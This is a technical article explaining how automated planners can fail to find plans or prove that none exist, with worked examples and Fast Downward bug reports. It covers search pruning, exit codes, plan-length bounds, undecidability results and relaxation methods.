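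**Width-limited search.** Width-limited search prunes more systematically, keeping only states that contain something new. The simplest version, IW(1), is a breadth-first search that discards a state unless it makes some fact true for the first time in the search, as *Novelty Messages Filtering for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning* (2019) explains. IW(2) also keeps a state if a pair of facts occurs together for the first time, IW(3) does the same with triples, and so on.

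IW(1) fails on the original parcel task. From the initial state, it keeps "robot in B, parcel in A", because the robot has not been in B before, and "robot in A, holding the parcel", because the parcel has not been in the gripper before. It then keeps "robot in C, parcel in A". But it discards "robot in B, holding the parcel", which the four-step plan passes through, because earlier states already had the robot in B and the parcel in the gripper, though never together. The queue soon empties, and the search stops after keeping four states.

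With the safety rule that the parcel must never be in B, IW(1) keeps the same four states, but now it discards only duplicates, so its empty queue proves that no plan exists. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) points out that a search that prunes only duplicates is already complete, and that running it again with a larger width would only repeat it. A program therefore has to record why it discarded states to tell the two runs apart. IW(2) solves the original task because a state here consists of just two values, so every new state is a new pair.

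**Beam search.** A beam search keeps only a fixed number of the most promising states at each step and abandons the others. A beam search that keeps one state may send the robot to B without the parcel if the heuristic rates this as highly as picking the parcel up. The robot continues to C, where it can only turn back, and the search ends because it has already visited every state reachable from there. A wider beam makes such failures less likely. An empty queue proves that no plan exists only if the search never abandoned a state that might lead to the goal.

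### Cost bounds and inexact duplicate detection

The three-step search of the parcel task showed that a bound can cut off the only plan. When the search also keeps a list of visited states, it can miss a plan *within* the bound. Suppose a depth-first search may use at most six actions. It reaches some state by a detour of five actions, but the goal is two actions further on, so it has to turn back. Later it reaches the same state by a direct route of three actions, finds it on the list and ignores it, and so misses a plan of five actions. To avoid this, the search has to store the length of the shortest route by which it has reached each state, and expand the state again if it finds a shorter one.

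Duplicate detection makes a negative answer unsound if it treats a new state as an old one, because the search then discards the new state and everything that can only be reached through it. Failing to detect a repeated state does not make the answer unsound, but the search expands that state again, which takes time and may prevent the search from ever stopping.

This second mistake is a risk when a program saves memory by storing a short fingerprint of each state in place of the state itself, because two different states can have the same fingerprint. If fingerprints of $b$ bits behave like random numbers, a search that stores $n$ states should expect about

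$$\frac{n^2}{2^{b+1}}$$

pairs of states with matching fingerprints. For a million states and 32 bits, this comes to about 116 pairs. For a billion states and 64 bits, it is about 0.03, so there is roughly a 3% chance of at least one match. Most matches would do no harm, since the discarded state is unlikely to be essential to every plan. The result may then be strong evidence that no plan exists, but it is not a proof. A program can restore the proof by storing the complete states and comparing them whenever two fingerprints match.

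### False dead ends

A heuristic is safe if it returns infinity only for dead ends. FF's heuristic, the length of a relaxed plan, is safe because any real plan also works when actions delete nothing, so a state with no relaxed plan has no real plan either. The heuristic misses some dead ends, but that only makes the search longer. In the parcel task with the safety rule, for example, it returns a finite value for the initial state because in the relaxed task the gripper still counts as empty after the robot has picked up the parcel.

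Most heuristics are safe for a similar reason. They solve a simplified problem, usually completely. Helmert explained this in *default implementation for dead_ends_are_reliable()/is_safe()*, a discussion that simon (2026) opened. The only heuristics from the literature that he knew to be unsafe by design were the causal graph heuristic and a close relative, which Fast Downward calls cg and cea.

*The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes the causal graph heuristic, which estimates how many actions it takes to change a variable from its current value to each of its other values. For each value, the heuristic keeps only the shortest way it finds of getting there and builds on the result without trying the alternatives. Suppose a robot can reach the second floor quickly by using up its only key card, or slowly by the stairs, and needs the card to get to the third floor. The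 heuristic keeps only the quick route, which uses up the card, so it returns infinity for the third floor even though the robot could get there by taking the stairs first. A more thorough method would avoid this, but deciding whether even these small problems have a solution is NP-complete.

Helmert wrote in 2006 that the heuristic had never failed on a solvable task in practice. Even so, if every remaining state looked like a dead end, the planner checked them with a separate, sound test and reported "unsolvable" only if the test confirmed that they all were. That caution was justified, since cea was the heuristic that failed on Logan's sliding-tile puzzle in 2022.

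Bugs in the program can also cause false dead ends. Kumar (2023), in *Lama first configuration unable to find a solution*, described a task in which a robot has to put two cans into a bucket. Eight steps are enough, four for each can: go to the can, grasp it, go to the bucket, and put the can in. Kumar ran Fast Downward in its lama-first configuration, which is based on LAMA, a planner that uses landmarks (facts that every plan must make true at some point). Fast Downward printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" A different configuration found a valid plan, and so did lama-first once Kumar stopped using the landmark heuristic to rank states.

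Clemens Büchner, one of the developers, replied that this part of the code had known problems with false claims of unsolvability. Kumar had used release 20.06, which Büchner could not build, but three newer releases all solved the task. Büchner suspected, but did not confirm, that the cause was a bug the developers had since fixed, and warned of further issues in the landmark code.

*LM heuristic crashes and/or wrongly reports dead ends* (malte, 2011) first reported one of these known problems. With the landmark heuristic, the planner exhausted its search space without finding a plan for a task that a search without a heuristic solved. The developers shrank the task in 2022, and in 2024 they explained the failure with an example that has only three facts, A, D and G. All are false at first, and the goal is G. D is a derived fact, meaning it is automatically true whenever A is. The first action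 makes A true, and the second requires D and makes G true, so the plan has two steps.

The planner had wrongly recorded that A must become true *before* D, although they become true together. After the first action, the heuristic therefore did not count D as reached. After the second, it did not count G as reached either, and it treated "G is false" as something that still had to happen first. No action makes G false, so the heuristic returned infinity and classified a goal state as a dead end.

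The documentation already warned in 2011 that the landmark heuristic could be unsafe on tasks with derived facts, but the code still marked it as safe. Helmert pointed out that this error probably explained why the search also failed when it combined the landmark heuristic with the FF heuristic, which is safe. Such a search should not discard a state just because an unsafe heuristic returns infinity. A planner required to produce a checkable certificate of unsolvability could not have produced a valid one for this task.

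In 2022 the developers tested a crude fix that removed the suspect orderings, and it did not noticeably hurt performance. They postponed the fix because they did not yet know how to treat derived facts properly. By September 2024 the failure had disappeared, but only because rewritten code no longer checked whether a plan violated the orderings. The wrong orderings were still there, and one developer warned that a planned improvement would probably bring the failure back. The bug report was still open in late 2025.

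Two reports from February 2026 concern the same kind of mistake. simon (2026), in *Unwanted unsafe pruning*, found that even when the user had switched off unsafe pruning, the planner could print "Initial state is a dead end" for a solvable task if all the heuristics were unsafe and returned infinity for the initial state. The other report, which prompted Helmert's explanation, concerned a constant heuristic that users could set to infinity. Fast Downward assumed that a heuristic was safe unless its programmer had specified otherwise, and nobody had done so for this one. Helmert doubted that anyone would run into this in practice. simon was more worried that a similar oversight in a future heuristic could go unnoticed for years and make the planner unsound in unexpected ways.

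### Following an incomplete search with a complete one

Incomplete searches are popular because they are often much faster. Planners commonly compensate for the incompleteness by running the fast search first and a complete one if it fails. FF, for example, first tries enforced hill-climbing with all its pruning rules. If that fails, it starts over with a best-first search that prunes only duplicates and states that its safe heuristic rules out. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2003) extends FF to numeric variables and uses the same fallback.

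Hoffmann and Nebel chose this arrangement because hill-climbing usually fails very quickly when it fails, so trying it first wastes little time. They had also tried restarting hill-climbing with random variations, but the new attempts ran into the same problems.

Width-limited search can also be combined with a complete search. According to *Planning for Novelty* (2021), a polynomial-time planner called 1-BFWS solved 73% of the benchmark problems with more than one goal. Dual-BFWS, which runs 1-BFWS first and then a complete search with other heuristics, came second in its track of a planning competition. One can also run IW(1), IW(2) and so on until a search finds a plan or prunes only duplicate states. In the worst case, the last of these searches considers every reachable state.

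The early Fast Downward had two fallbacks of this kind. First, if the sound test refuted the causal graph heuristic's dead ends, the planner restarted with FF's heuristic. The second was in an experimental search method that worked on one goal at a time. It initially excluded any action that would undo a goal it had already achieved, and if this failed, it tried again without the restriction.

In all these combinations, only the complete search can justify the answer "no plan exists". If it runs out of time, the result is a timeout, even if the fast search has already emptied its queue.

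Another solution is to use the same advice to decide what to try first, without discarding anything. Fast Downward can do this with its "preferred operators", which are similar to helpful actions. It keeps one queue with all successors and another with only the preferred ones, and takes states from the two in turn. The preferred states come up much sooner because their queue is shorter. Best-first width search likewise ranks states by novelty without pruning them. Such a search can still prove that no plan exists, but the ranking does not help on an unsolvable task, because the search has to get through the whole queue anyway.

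### Fast Downward's exit codes

Programs that call a planner need to know whether it has proved that no plan exists or has only failed to find one. In 2012, rpgoldman asked for a way to tell an exhausted search from an error, and Helmert suggested one exit code for "no plan found", one for incorrect usage and one for everything else. That would have met the request, but the first code would have covered both cases. In 2013, the developers adopted separate codes for provably unsolvable tasks and for incomplete algorithms that had found no solution.

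These became codes 11 and 12 in a revision that silvan (2017) proposed in *Driver* and the developers merged in July 2018. silvan suggested that the planner could return 0, the usual code for success, whenever nothing had gone seriously wrong, because someone who sets a ten-second limit expects many runs to end without a plan. Helmert objected that this would discard relevant information, since someone writing a script around a planner first needs to know whether it found a plan. Helmert compared this with the search program grep, which returns a non-zero code if it finds no match, although no error has occurred.

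In September 2025, Fast Downward's exit-code table defined 11 as "provably unsolvable with current bound" and listed hill-climbing as the only search that used it. Hill-climbing is incomplete, but if a safe heuristic returns infinity for the initial state, no plan exists, whichever search is running. A* with no heuristic considers every reachable state, yet it returned 12 when it found no plan.

A change that gabi started in February 2026 has the search method, the queue and the pruning method each declare whether they can lose plans, and each heuristic declare whether it is safe. The developers tested the change on a small Blocksworld task that they had made unsolvable. They had to choose the task carefully because the program that translates the input into Fast Downward's internal format detects some unsolvable tasks and replaces them with a trivial one.

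| Search | Exit code |
|---|---|
| A* without a heuristic | 11 |
| A* with a safe heuristic (LM-cut) | 11 |
| Two queues in turn, one with a heuristic that always returns infinity and one with a safe heuristic | 11 |
| Two queues in turn, both with unsafe heuristics | 12 |
| Best-first search restricted to preferred operators | 12 |
| Enforced hill-climbing | 12 |

The third and fourth rows show that one safe queue is enough, because it keeps every state that might lead to the goal even if the other queue discards them all. The last three searches return 12 although the task is unsolvable. The planner classifies the configuration as complete or incomplete before it reads the task, so it does not detect when an incomplete search has discarded no state that could lead to the goal.

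Since the developers merged this work in July 2026, code 11 has meant that no plan of any cost exists, because complete searches with a cost bound now return 13. Code 12 means that an incomplete search ended without finding a plan. If an older version returned code 12, one has to check the configuration to see whether the search was incomplete.

The printed messages also needed correcting. In the run that puzzled Trappmann in 2021, some searches printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Even "no better solution" would have been false, because the best plan in the run had 112 steps and Trappmann knew of solutions with fewer than 80. The searches that printed the line were incomplete and had missed these shorter solutions.

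In the 2026 discussion, simon proposed replacing it with three messages: one stating only that the search ended without finding a solution, one that no solution exists, and one that none exists within a given cost bound. Other software has to follow these changes. L2P, for instance, has its own copy of Fast Downward's exit codes, which goes straight from 12 to 20.

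## Why can some planners never answer that no plan exists?

A search that records every state it has seen must run out of new ones if the number of states is finite. Many planners have no such stopping point because they try longer and longer plans, treat the same situation at two different times as two states, or sample a continuous space at random. Such a planner will eventually find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it keeps going until someone stops it. For some kinds of planning task, no program can do better in general.

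### Planning by satisfiability

One common method uses a SAT solver to search for a plan. The planner chooses a horizon $k$ and writes a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when the task has a plan with at most $k$ actions. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes an encoding with a variable for every fact at each point in time and for every action at each step. For the parcel task, one variable might stand for "the robot is in B after two actions" and another for "the fourth action drops the parcel in C". The clauses fix the initial state, require the goal at the end and make each step obey the actions' preconditions and effects. A satisfying assignment can be read as a plan.

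The planner usually starts with a small horizon and increases it until a formula is satisfiable, as Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, explain. On the original parcel task, horizons 1 to 3 fail and horizon 4 gives the plan. Under the safety rule that keeps the parcel out of B, every formula is unsatisfiable and the planner never stops. By horizon 1,000 it has proved that no plan has at most 1,000 actions, which leaves longer plans open. (Some encodings allow several actions in one step if their order doesn't matter. A horizon of 1,000 then covers some longer plans, but still not all of them.)

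To stop, the planner needs a completeness threshold, which is a number $N$ such that if the task has any plan, it has one with at most $N$ actions. If the formula for horizon $N$ is unsatisfiable, no plan exists.

The simplest threshold is the number of states minus one, since a shortest plan never visits a state twice. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) uses a bound of this kind, $2^{|F|}$ for a task with $|F|$ facts, in a proof about computational complexity, where an exponentially long formula does no harm. For a real planner it is useless, because 30 facts already give a horizon of over a billion. Here are some thresholds for the parcel task with the safety rule:

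| How to obtain the threshold | Actions |
|---|---|
| All 12 combinations of the two variables, minus one | 11 |
| The 8 states that the rule permits, minus one | 7 |
| Longest loop-free path from any of the 12 combinations | 6 |
| Longest loop-free path from the initial state | 2 |

There are eight permitted states. In six of them, the parcel lies in A or C and the robot is in any room. In the other two, the robot holds the parcel in A or C. The path with six actions starts with the parcel lying in B, which can't happen under the rule. On that path, the robot walks from A to B, picks the parcel up, carries it to A, drops it and walks through B to C. From the real initial state, the longest path without a repeated state is the two-action walk from A through B to C, so refuting horizon 2 is enough to prove that no plan exists.

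### Computing a usable bound

The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest loop-free path in the state space. The *diameter* is a tighter threshold. It is the fewest actions needed to get from one state to another when the two are as far apart as possible. If there are four states and each can be reached from any other in one action, the diameter is 1 but the recurrence diameter is 3.

Both are hard to compute from a description in terms of facts and actions. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (Abdulaziz and Berger, 2020) states that computing the recurrence diameter is NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, a class that includes all of PSPACE. Finding this stopping point exactly can thus be harder than deciding whether a plan exists. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) concludes that the recurrence diameter of a whole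 task is useless as a threshold in practice, because no practical way to compute it or bound it tightly is known.

Abdulaziz and Berger compute it only for small parts of a task and combine the results into a bound for the whole. This can lower the threshold. For example, ten independent switches have 1,024 states together, so counting states gives a threshold of 1,023. But each switch needs at most one action, so adding up the parts gives 10. In most tasks the parts depend on each other, and the combined bound grows faster.

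For each part, a solver checks whether some path visits $k+1$ different states, increasing $k$ until no such path exists. The formula compares every pair of states on the path, so its size grows with $k^2$. The last check is the hardest because the solver must in effect explore the whole state space of that part. The largest recurrence diameter that Abdulaziz and Berger computed was 93.

They compared this with an older method that uses the *traversal diameter*, which is one less than the largest number of different states that a single path can visit when it is allowed to repeat states. In a star-shaped state space with 1,000 outer states around a central one, a path can visit all 1,001 states by returning to the centre each time, so the traversal diameter is 1,000. A loop-free path can pass through the centre only once, so the recurrence diameter is 2. The table gives rounded results for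 several benchmark domains. Each task had a limit of 20 minutes, and the results count only bounds below a billion.

| Domain | Tasks | Bounded by the older method | Range of bounds | Bounded by the new method | Range of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 407 | 406 | 70 to 4 million | 194 | 60 to 10,000 |
| Woodworking | 60 | 10 | 200 to 80 million | 3 | 60 to 10,000 |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 5 | 1,000 to 500 million | 1 | 8 |
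| Zeno | 50 | 50 | 40 to 500,000 | 1 | 40 |
| Elevators | 210 | 14 | 3 million to 1 billion | 0 | none |

The two methods bounded different sets of tasks, so the ranges are not directly comparable, but bounds in the millions are of little use as horizons. Abdulaziz and Berger also gave the bounds to Madagascar, a SAT-based planner, as horizons. With a combination of the two methods, it solved 192 Logistics tasks instead of 170, but only one Zeno task instead of 31, because computing the tighter bound took too long. The theory that justifies combining the parts does not yet cover bounds that consider only paths from the initial state, like the 2 in the parcel example, and Abdulaziz and Berger leave these to future work.

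Sometimes one can prove a bound on plan length for a whole class of tasks. Edelkamp and colleagues established a bound of 39 actions for all tasks with six variables and one precondition and one effect per action. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) obtains bounds from policies, which are rules that limit the actions a search considers. If a policy solves a class of tasks and meets a condition that guarantees termination, the search returns a plan for every solvable task in the class and reports failure on all the others. Every solvable task then has a plan of length polynomial in the number of objects. Therefore, no such policy can solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. For the same reason, none can solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban unless NP = PSPACE. The answer "no plan" also depends on a proof that the policy solves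 the whole class, because success on a set of test tasks doesn't establish this.

Even with a correct bound, a planner can wrongly conclude that no plan exists if its formula is incorrect. Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote an encoder of about 1,200 lines and proved it correct with 17,500 lines of machine-checked proof. They compared its formulas with Madagascar's and found at least 24 cases in which Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula although a plan fitted within the horizon. Their encoder often ran out of memory, but it supplies the last component needed for a fully verified planner of this type, because verified programs for SAT solving and plan-length bounds already exist.

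### Robots that can always wait

In multi-agent path finding, several robots must reach their destinations without colliding. *Conflict-based search*, a popular method, first finds the shortest path for each robot separately. If two robots would enter the same cell at time 1, the search splits into two branches, each barring one of the robots from that cell at that time. In each branch, it plans a new path for the barred robot, looks for the next collision and splits again, always continuing with the branch whose paths have the smallest total length. If a collision-free solution exists, the search finds one with the smallest possible total length.

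*On the Completeness of Conflict-Based Search* (Walker and Sturtevant, 2024) gives a simple case in which the search never stops. Two robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor with three cells and have to swap places. A robot barred from the middle cell at time 1 can wait and enter it at time 2. This only delays the collision, and the search can go on adding delays forever.

The robots in the corridor can reach only three arrangements, so a search over arrangements would exhaust them immediately. But conflict-based search includes time in the state, so the same arrangement a moment later counts as new, and the search can continue forever. One could stop it once its tree exceeds a theoretical maximum size, but for this corridor that maximum is on the order of $2^{162}$ nodes.

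The usual remedy is a separate algorithm that only decides whether a solution exists. In the standard version of the problem, where every move takes one time step, this test takes polynomial time, although finding an optimal solution is NP-hard. One can run the test before conflict-based search or alongside it, and stop if no solution exists.

Walker and Sturtevant know of no such test that works generally when moves have different durations. Running the standard test on the map is not enough, because robots that could pass each other if they were points may collide once their size is considered. *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) proves that a version of the search that optimises several objectives at once terminates if a solution exists, but notes that this version, too, may not terminate if there is none.

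Walker and Sturtevant fix this by changing how the search recognises repeated states. It compares the robots' positions and the time differences between robots, but ignores the total elapsed time. If all the robots return to an earlier arrangement with the same time differences, they have made a loop that an optimal solution would leave out. If durations are rational numbers, there are only finitely many combinations of positions and time differences, so the search must stop. In the corridor, it stops after five expansions.

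The extra check increased running time by at most about 3%, and usually by far less. It found only 29 loops in nearly 32,000 experiments. The standard benchmarks contain no unsolvable instances, so a planner could do very well on them and still never terminate on an unsolvable instance.

### Sampling a continuous space

A robot arm's configuration is the list of its joint angles. Motion planning means finding a continuous path from a start to a goal through collision-free configurations. *Sampling-based* planners pick configurations at random, discard those in which the arm collides with something, and connect nearby ones by short collision-free movements until a chain links the start to the goal.

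Their usual guarantee is *probabilistic completeness*, which *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) defines as finding a solution, if one exists, as time goes to infinity. More precisely, for every solvable problem covered by the guarantee,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{the planner has found a path after } n \text{ samples}) = 1.$$

The guarantee does not apply to problems without a solution, and it gives no number of samples after which the planner may stop. Suppose every path leads through a narrow passage that takes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the space, and the planner needs at least one sample inside it. The probability that $n$ uniform samples all miss the passage is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a million samples all miss it 37% of the time. Ten million samples almost always hit it, but $\varepsilon$ is unknown, and they would probably all miss a passage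 a thousand times smaller. However many samples the planner takes, some solvable problem has a passage narrow enough for all of them to miss.

Some planners give a weaker negative answer. A planner that keeps only useful samples can estimate the probability that no path exists once it has gone a long time without adding a sample. Planners that place their samples in a regular pattern can rule out every path except those through a narrow passage, according to *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024).

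To prove that no path exists, a planner must find a barrier of colliding configurations that every path from start to goal would cross. For a single joint that turns between 0 and 180 degrees, one blocked angle between start and goal is enough. Two joints need an unbroken line of blocked configurations, and three need a surface. Testing a finite set of points does not by itself rule out gaps between them. A planner can rule out these gaps by calculating how deeply the robot overlaps an obstacle at each point, which gives how far the robot could move and still collide.

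*An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) presents a method that divides the space into a grid, fills in only part of the grid by sampling, and checks whether blocked cells separate the start from the goal. If they do, the method returns this barrier as a certificate that no path exists. The certificate is valid for the continuous space only if every cell in the barrier is blocked throughout, not just at the point tested. Robots often move obstacles when they can't find a path, so a false certificate could lead a robot to move them unnecessarily.

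The main difficulty is the number of joints. With 100 grid cells per joint, three joints give a million cells and six give a trillion. A barrier has one dimension fewer than the space, but for six joints it could still take around ten billion cells. Some methods prove infeasibility only in special cases, such as a single rigid object passing through a narrow gate. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* notes that others work in general configuration spaces, including one that combines learning with sampling.

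### Planning tasks that no algorithm can decide

A threshold always exists for classical planning tasks, though it may be too large to use. For some richer kinds of task, plan existence is *undecidable*.

Many of these undecidable problems are still *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can find a plan whenever one exists, for example by trying all action sequences in order of length. No program can confirm every case in which no plan exists. If one could, we could run it alongside the first, and one of the two would always stop with the right answer, which would make the problem decidable. For the same reason, no single system of checkable certificates covers all the unsolvable tasks, however long the certificates are. Individual tasks may still be easy to prove unsolvable.

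*Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) traces undecidability to function symbols, which build new objects out of old ones. An action might turn "$x$ is a label" into "copy($x$) is a label". Starting from one label, the planner can produce a copy, a copy of the copy and so on, so it never runs out of new states. If the goal is to open a door and no action opens doors, a person sees at once that the task is unsolvable, but a plain search runs forever.

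Erol and colleagues prove the general result by translating logic programs into planning problems. A rule such as "A holds if B holds" becomes an action with precondition B that adds A, and the goal is reachable exactly when the program can derive it. Logic programs with function symbols can express any computation, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. Plan existence remains undecidable even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition. It is decidable if there are no function symbols and only finitely many named objects.

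Numeric variables without an upper limit also create infinitely many states. A *register program* is a list of instructions that add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. A planning task can represent each counter with a numeric variable and the current line with ordinary facts. Gnad and colleagues showed in *Planning over Integers* that such tasks can also reproduce the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $n$ with $3n+1$. Such a task can have a plan exactly when the process reaches 1 from a given starting number.

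Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) report in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* that plan existence is undecidable with two numeric variables and one true-or-false variable, even if actions only add constants and conditions are linear inequalities. They prove that it is decidable without the true-or-false variable. The actions' preconditions divide the plane into finitely many regions, and repeating actions within a region leads out of it at regularly spaced points, such as 3, 8, 13 and so on. Their algorithm searches over these sequences, each of which can represent infinitely many states, and always terminates. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* shows that plan existence is also decidable, in PSPACE, if changes to the numeric variables do not depend on any other variables.

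In hierarchical planning, the goal is to carry out abstract tasks such as "deliver all parcels", and methods break each task into smaller ones until only actions remain. Methods can be recursive. For example, "deliver all parcels" may become "deliver one parcel, then deliver all parcels". Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in the 1990s that plan existence is undecidable in hierarchical planning. Their proof uses context-free grammars, which build words by repeatedly replacing symbols, much as methods replace tasks. No algorithm can decide for every pair of these grammars whether they have a word in common. To turn this question into a planning problem, one creates an abstract task for each grammar and lets their steps interleave, with preconditions that require every letter from the first to be matched by the same letter from the second. A plan exists exactly when the grammars share a word.

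If all subtasks must follow a fixed order, they cannot be interleaved and plan existence becomes decidable, but a particular planner may still run forever. *SibylSat* (2024) describes a planner for ordered hierarchies whose greedy search could keep expanding a recursive task without end. The remedy is to limit the depth of recursion and raise the limit step by step, so that the planner eventually reaches any plan that exists. If no plan exists, the planner could keep raising the limit forever, unless a search finishes without the limit having cut anything off.

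**Hybrid systems.** Hybrid systems combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a rover's position and battery charge. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, points out that plan existence is undecidable for these systems in general, so when a planner fails, it is unclear whether the task is unsolvable or the planner has reached its limits. The problem is undecidable again because such a system can simulate a register program, here by storing a counter in a continuous value. For example, it can store the number $n$ as a delay of $1/2^n$ seconds. If the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed, plan existence is decidable and PSPACE-complete. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can be paused, makes it undecidable.

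**Knowledge.** Plan existence can also be undecidable when actions change what agents know about the world and about each other's knowledge. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) proves this for two or more agents, even if actions only convey information and change no physical facts. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, which is to decide whether tiles from a given set, each with one word on top and another below, can be placed in a row so that both lines spell the same text, with repeats allowed. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. Plan existence is decidable for a single agent that always knows what it does not know.

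A practical way around undecidability is to limit the length of plans. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) includes a maximum number of actions in the planning problem and defines "unsolvable" as having no plan within that limit. Under this definition, a rover's planning problem is unsolvable if its battery is too weak for every possible route, but also if the rover would succeed with one more action than the limit allows.

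## How can non-existence be proved without visiting every state?

A planner can often prove a task unsolvable by studying a relaxation, a simplified version of the task in which every plan for the original still works. If the relaxation has no plan, neither does the original. Finding a plan for the relaxation doesn't show that the original has one, because that plan may work only because of the simplification.

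The planner can then make the relaxation stricter and try again. The planner in *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* works this way, and on an unsolvable task it is guaranteed to reach an unsolvable relaxation eventually, but that relaxation may be as hard to handle as the task itself. The methods below differ in what they simplify, and each fails on some tasks that another can prove unsolvable.

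### Ignoring deletions

The delete relaxation, which FF uses to estimate distances, lets actions add facts but never delete them. If a goal fact is still missing once no action can add anything new, no plan exists. For example, if we brick up the doorway between rooms B and C in the parcel task, "robot in C" never becomes true, and so neither does "parcel in C".

The delete relaxation does not prove that the parcel task with the safety rule is unsolvable. Entering B requires the fact "gripper empty", which stays true in the relaxation even after the robot picks up the parcel, so the four-step plan that the rule is meant to forbid still works there.

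Simple reachability checks can still settle many tasks. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) reports that the preprocessor of OPTIC, a planner for tasks with timing, recognised 101 tasks in one domain as unsolvable because no robot had enough charge to move. But more sophisticated methods don't always detect more. Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014) point out in *"Distance"? Who Cares?* that heuristics based on relaxed plans or landmarks detect no more dead ends than $h^{\max}$, a simple heuristic that returns infinity exactly when the delete relaxation has no plan.

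### Tracking pairs of facts

The $h^2$ method asks which *pairs* of facts might be true at the same time. It first marks all pairs that are true in the initial state. It then goes through the actions repeatedly and marks a new pair $\{p,q\}$ if some action could produce it, which can happen in two ways:

- The action adds both $p$ and $q$, and every pair among its preconditions is marked.
- The action adds $p$ and does not delete $q$, and every pair among its preconditions and $q$ is marked.

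If all the pairs in a state are marked, so are all the pairs in any state reachable from it by one action. By induction, every pair that occurs in a reachable state ends up marked. If the goal contains a fact or pair that never gets marked, no plan exists. With 1,000 facts there are about 500,000 pairs to consider, compared with up to $2^{1000}$ states.

The parcel task has eight facts (three for the robot's room, three for where the parcel lies, "robot holds parcel" and "gripper empty") and therefore 28 pairs, of which $h^2$ marks only eight under the safety rule. It never marks "robot holds parcel" together with "gripper empty", because picking up the parcel deletes "gripper empty" and dropping it deletes "robot holds parcel". The robot would need both facts to carry the parcel into B, so "robot holds parcel" is never marked together with "robot in B", and therefore never with "robot in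 C". This means the robot can't drop the parcel in C, so the task is unsolvable.

Pairs are not enough if the conflict involves more facts. Suppose three people have to sit in a van with two seats. Any two of them can be in the van together, so $h^2$ doesn't detect that the goal is impossible, but $h^3$, which tracks triples, does. With eleven people and ten seats, any ten people fit, so the planner would have to track combinations of eleven facts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with their size.

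A person sees the answer immediately because it doesn't matter who sits where. Planners that don't detect this kind of symmetry can have great difficulty. *Deciding Unsolvability in Temporal Planning under Action Non-Self-Overlapping* (Panjkovic, Micheli and Cimatti, 2022) introduced two methods that far outperformed other planners on temporal tasks without plans. But the 2025 comparison that included OPTIC found that one domain, MatchCellar, seems hard for every solver tested. Proving that a MatchCellar task has no plan requires exploiting either the symmetry between repair actions or special knowledge of the domain, and none of the solvers does so.

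### Leaving out variables

A projection keeps some of a task's variables and deletes the others from the initial state, actions and goal. This only removes requirements, so every plan for the original task also works in the projection, and if any projection is unsolvable, so is the original task. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) proposes checking all projections onto one variable, then all projections onto two, and so on up to some limit $k$.

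One of their tests shows why this can be much faster than search. A truck that carries one package at a time has to deliver two packages along a one-way road, so it can't come back for the second. Elsewhere in the same task, another truck has to deliver eight packages between eight connected locations, which is easy. An exhaustive search has to combine each situation on the one-way road with each of the about 268 million arrangements of the other truck and its packages. The projection method found the contradiction in 106 milliseconds, using only four variables.

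With $n$ variables, $m$ actions and at most $d$ values per variable, checking all projections of size $k$ takes time

$$O\left(\binom{n}{k}\, d^{2k}\, m\right).$$

This check takes polynomial time for a fixed $k$, but the exponent grows with $k$. Bäckström and colleagues prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, no algorithm for the check can avoid that growth entirely. They reduce the work by skipping projections that contain no goal variable or that split into unrelated parts. For one test task, this cut the number of six-variable projections from 54,264 to 7,012.

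The method was tested on six unsolvable tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each, and it proved all six unsolvable in times ranging from 15 milliseconds to about five minutes. The $h^m$ methods, which track combinations of up to $m$ facts, together proved four. iPDB, which examines a smaller selection of projections, proved three but was faster on those. FF failed on all six. LAMA and two versions of Fast Downward each proved only one, a task with two locked rooms that each contain the other's key. They took 17 to 26 minutes on it, while a search without any heuristic took ten seconds.

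Projections can also hide contradictions that are obvious from the full task. Bäckström and colleagues describe $n$ switches arranged in a circle, all off. Each can be turned on only if the one before it is on, and the goal is to turn one of them on. Leaving out any switch removes a precondition from the next one, so every projection onto fewer than $n$ variables has a plan. But in the full task no action can be applied at the start, so an ordinary search stops after one state.

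The methods can also be combined. In a block-stacking task where A must be on B and B on A, Bäckström and colleagues needed projections onto six variables to find the contradiction. Three variables were enough once they discarded states containing facts that exclude each other, such as a block being in two places. With this addition, the method proved a 64-block version unsolvable in about five minutes. The largest version that $h^2$ proved unsolvable had 16 blocks.

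### Grouping states together

Merge-and-shrink starts with one variable and adds the others one at a time. After each addition, it groups states to keep the result small enough to store. Whenever an action leads from one state to another, it also leads from the first state's group to the second's, so every plan is also a path through the groups. If no path leads from the initial state's group to a group containing a goal state, the task is unsolvable.

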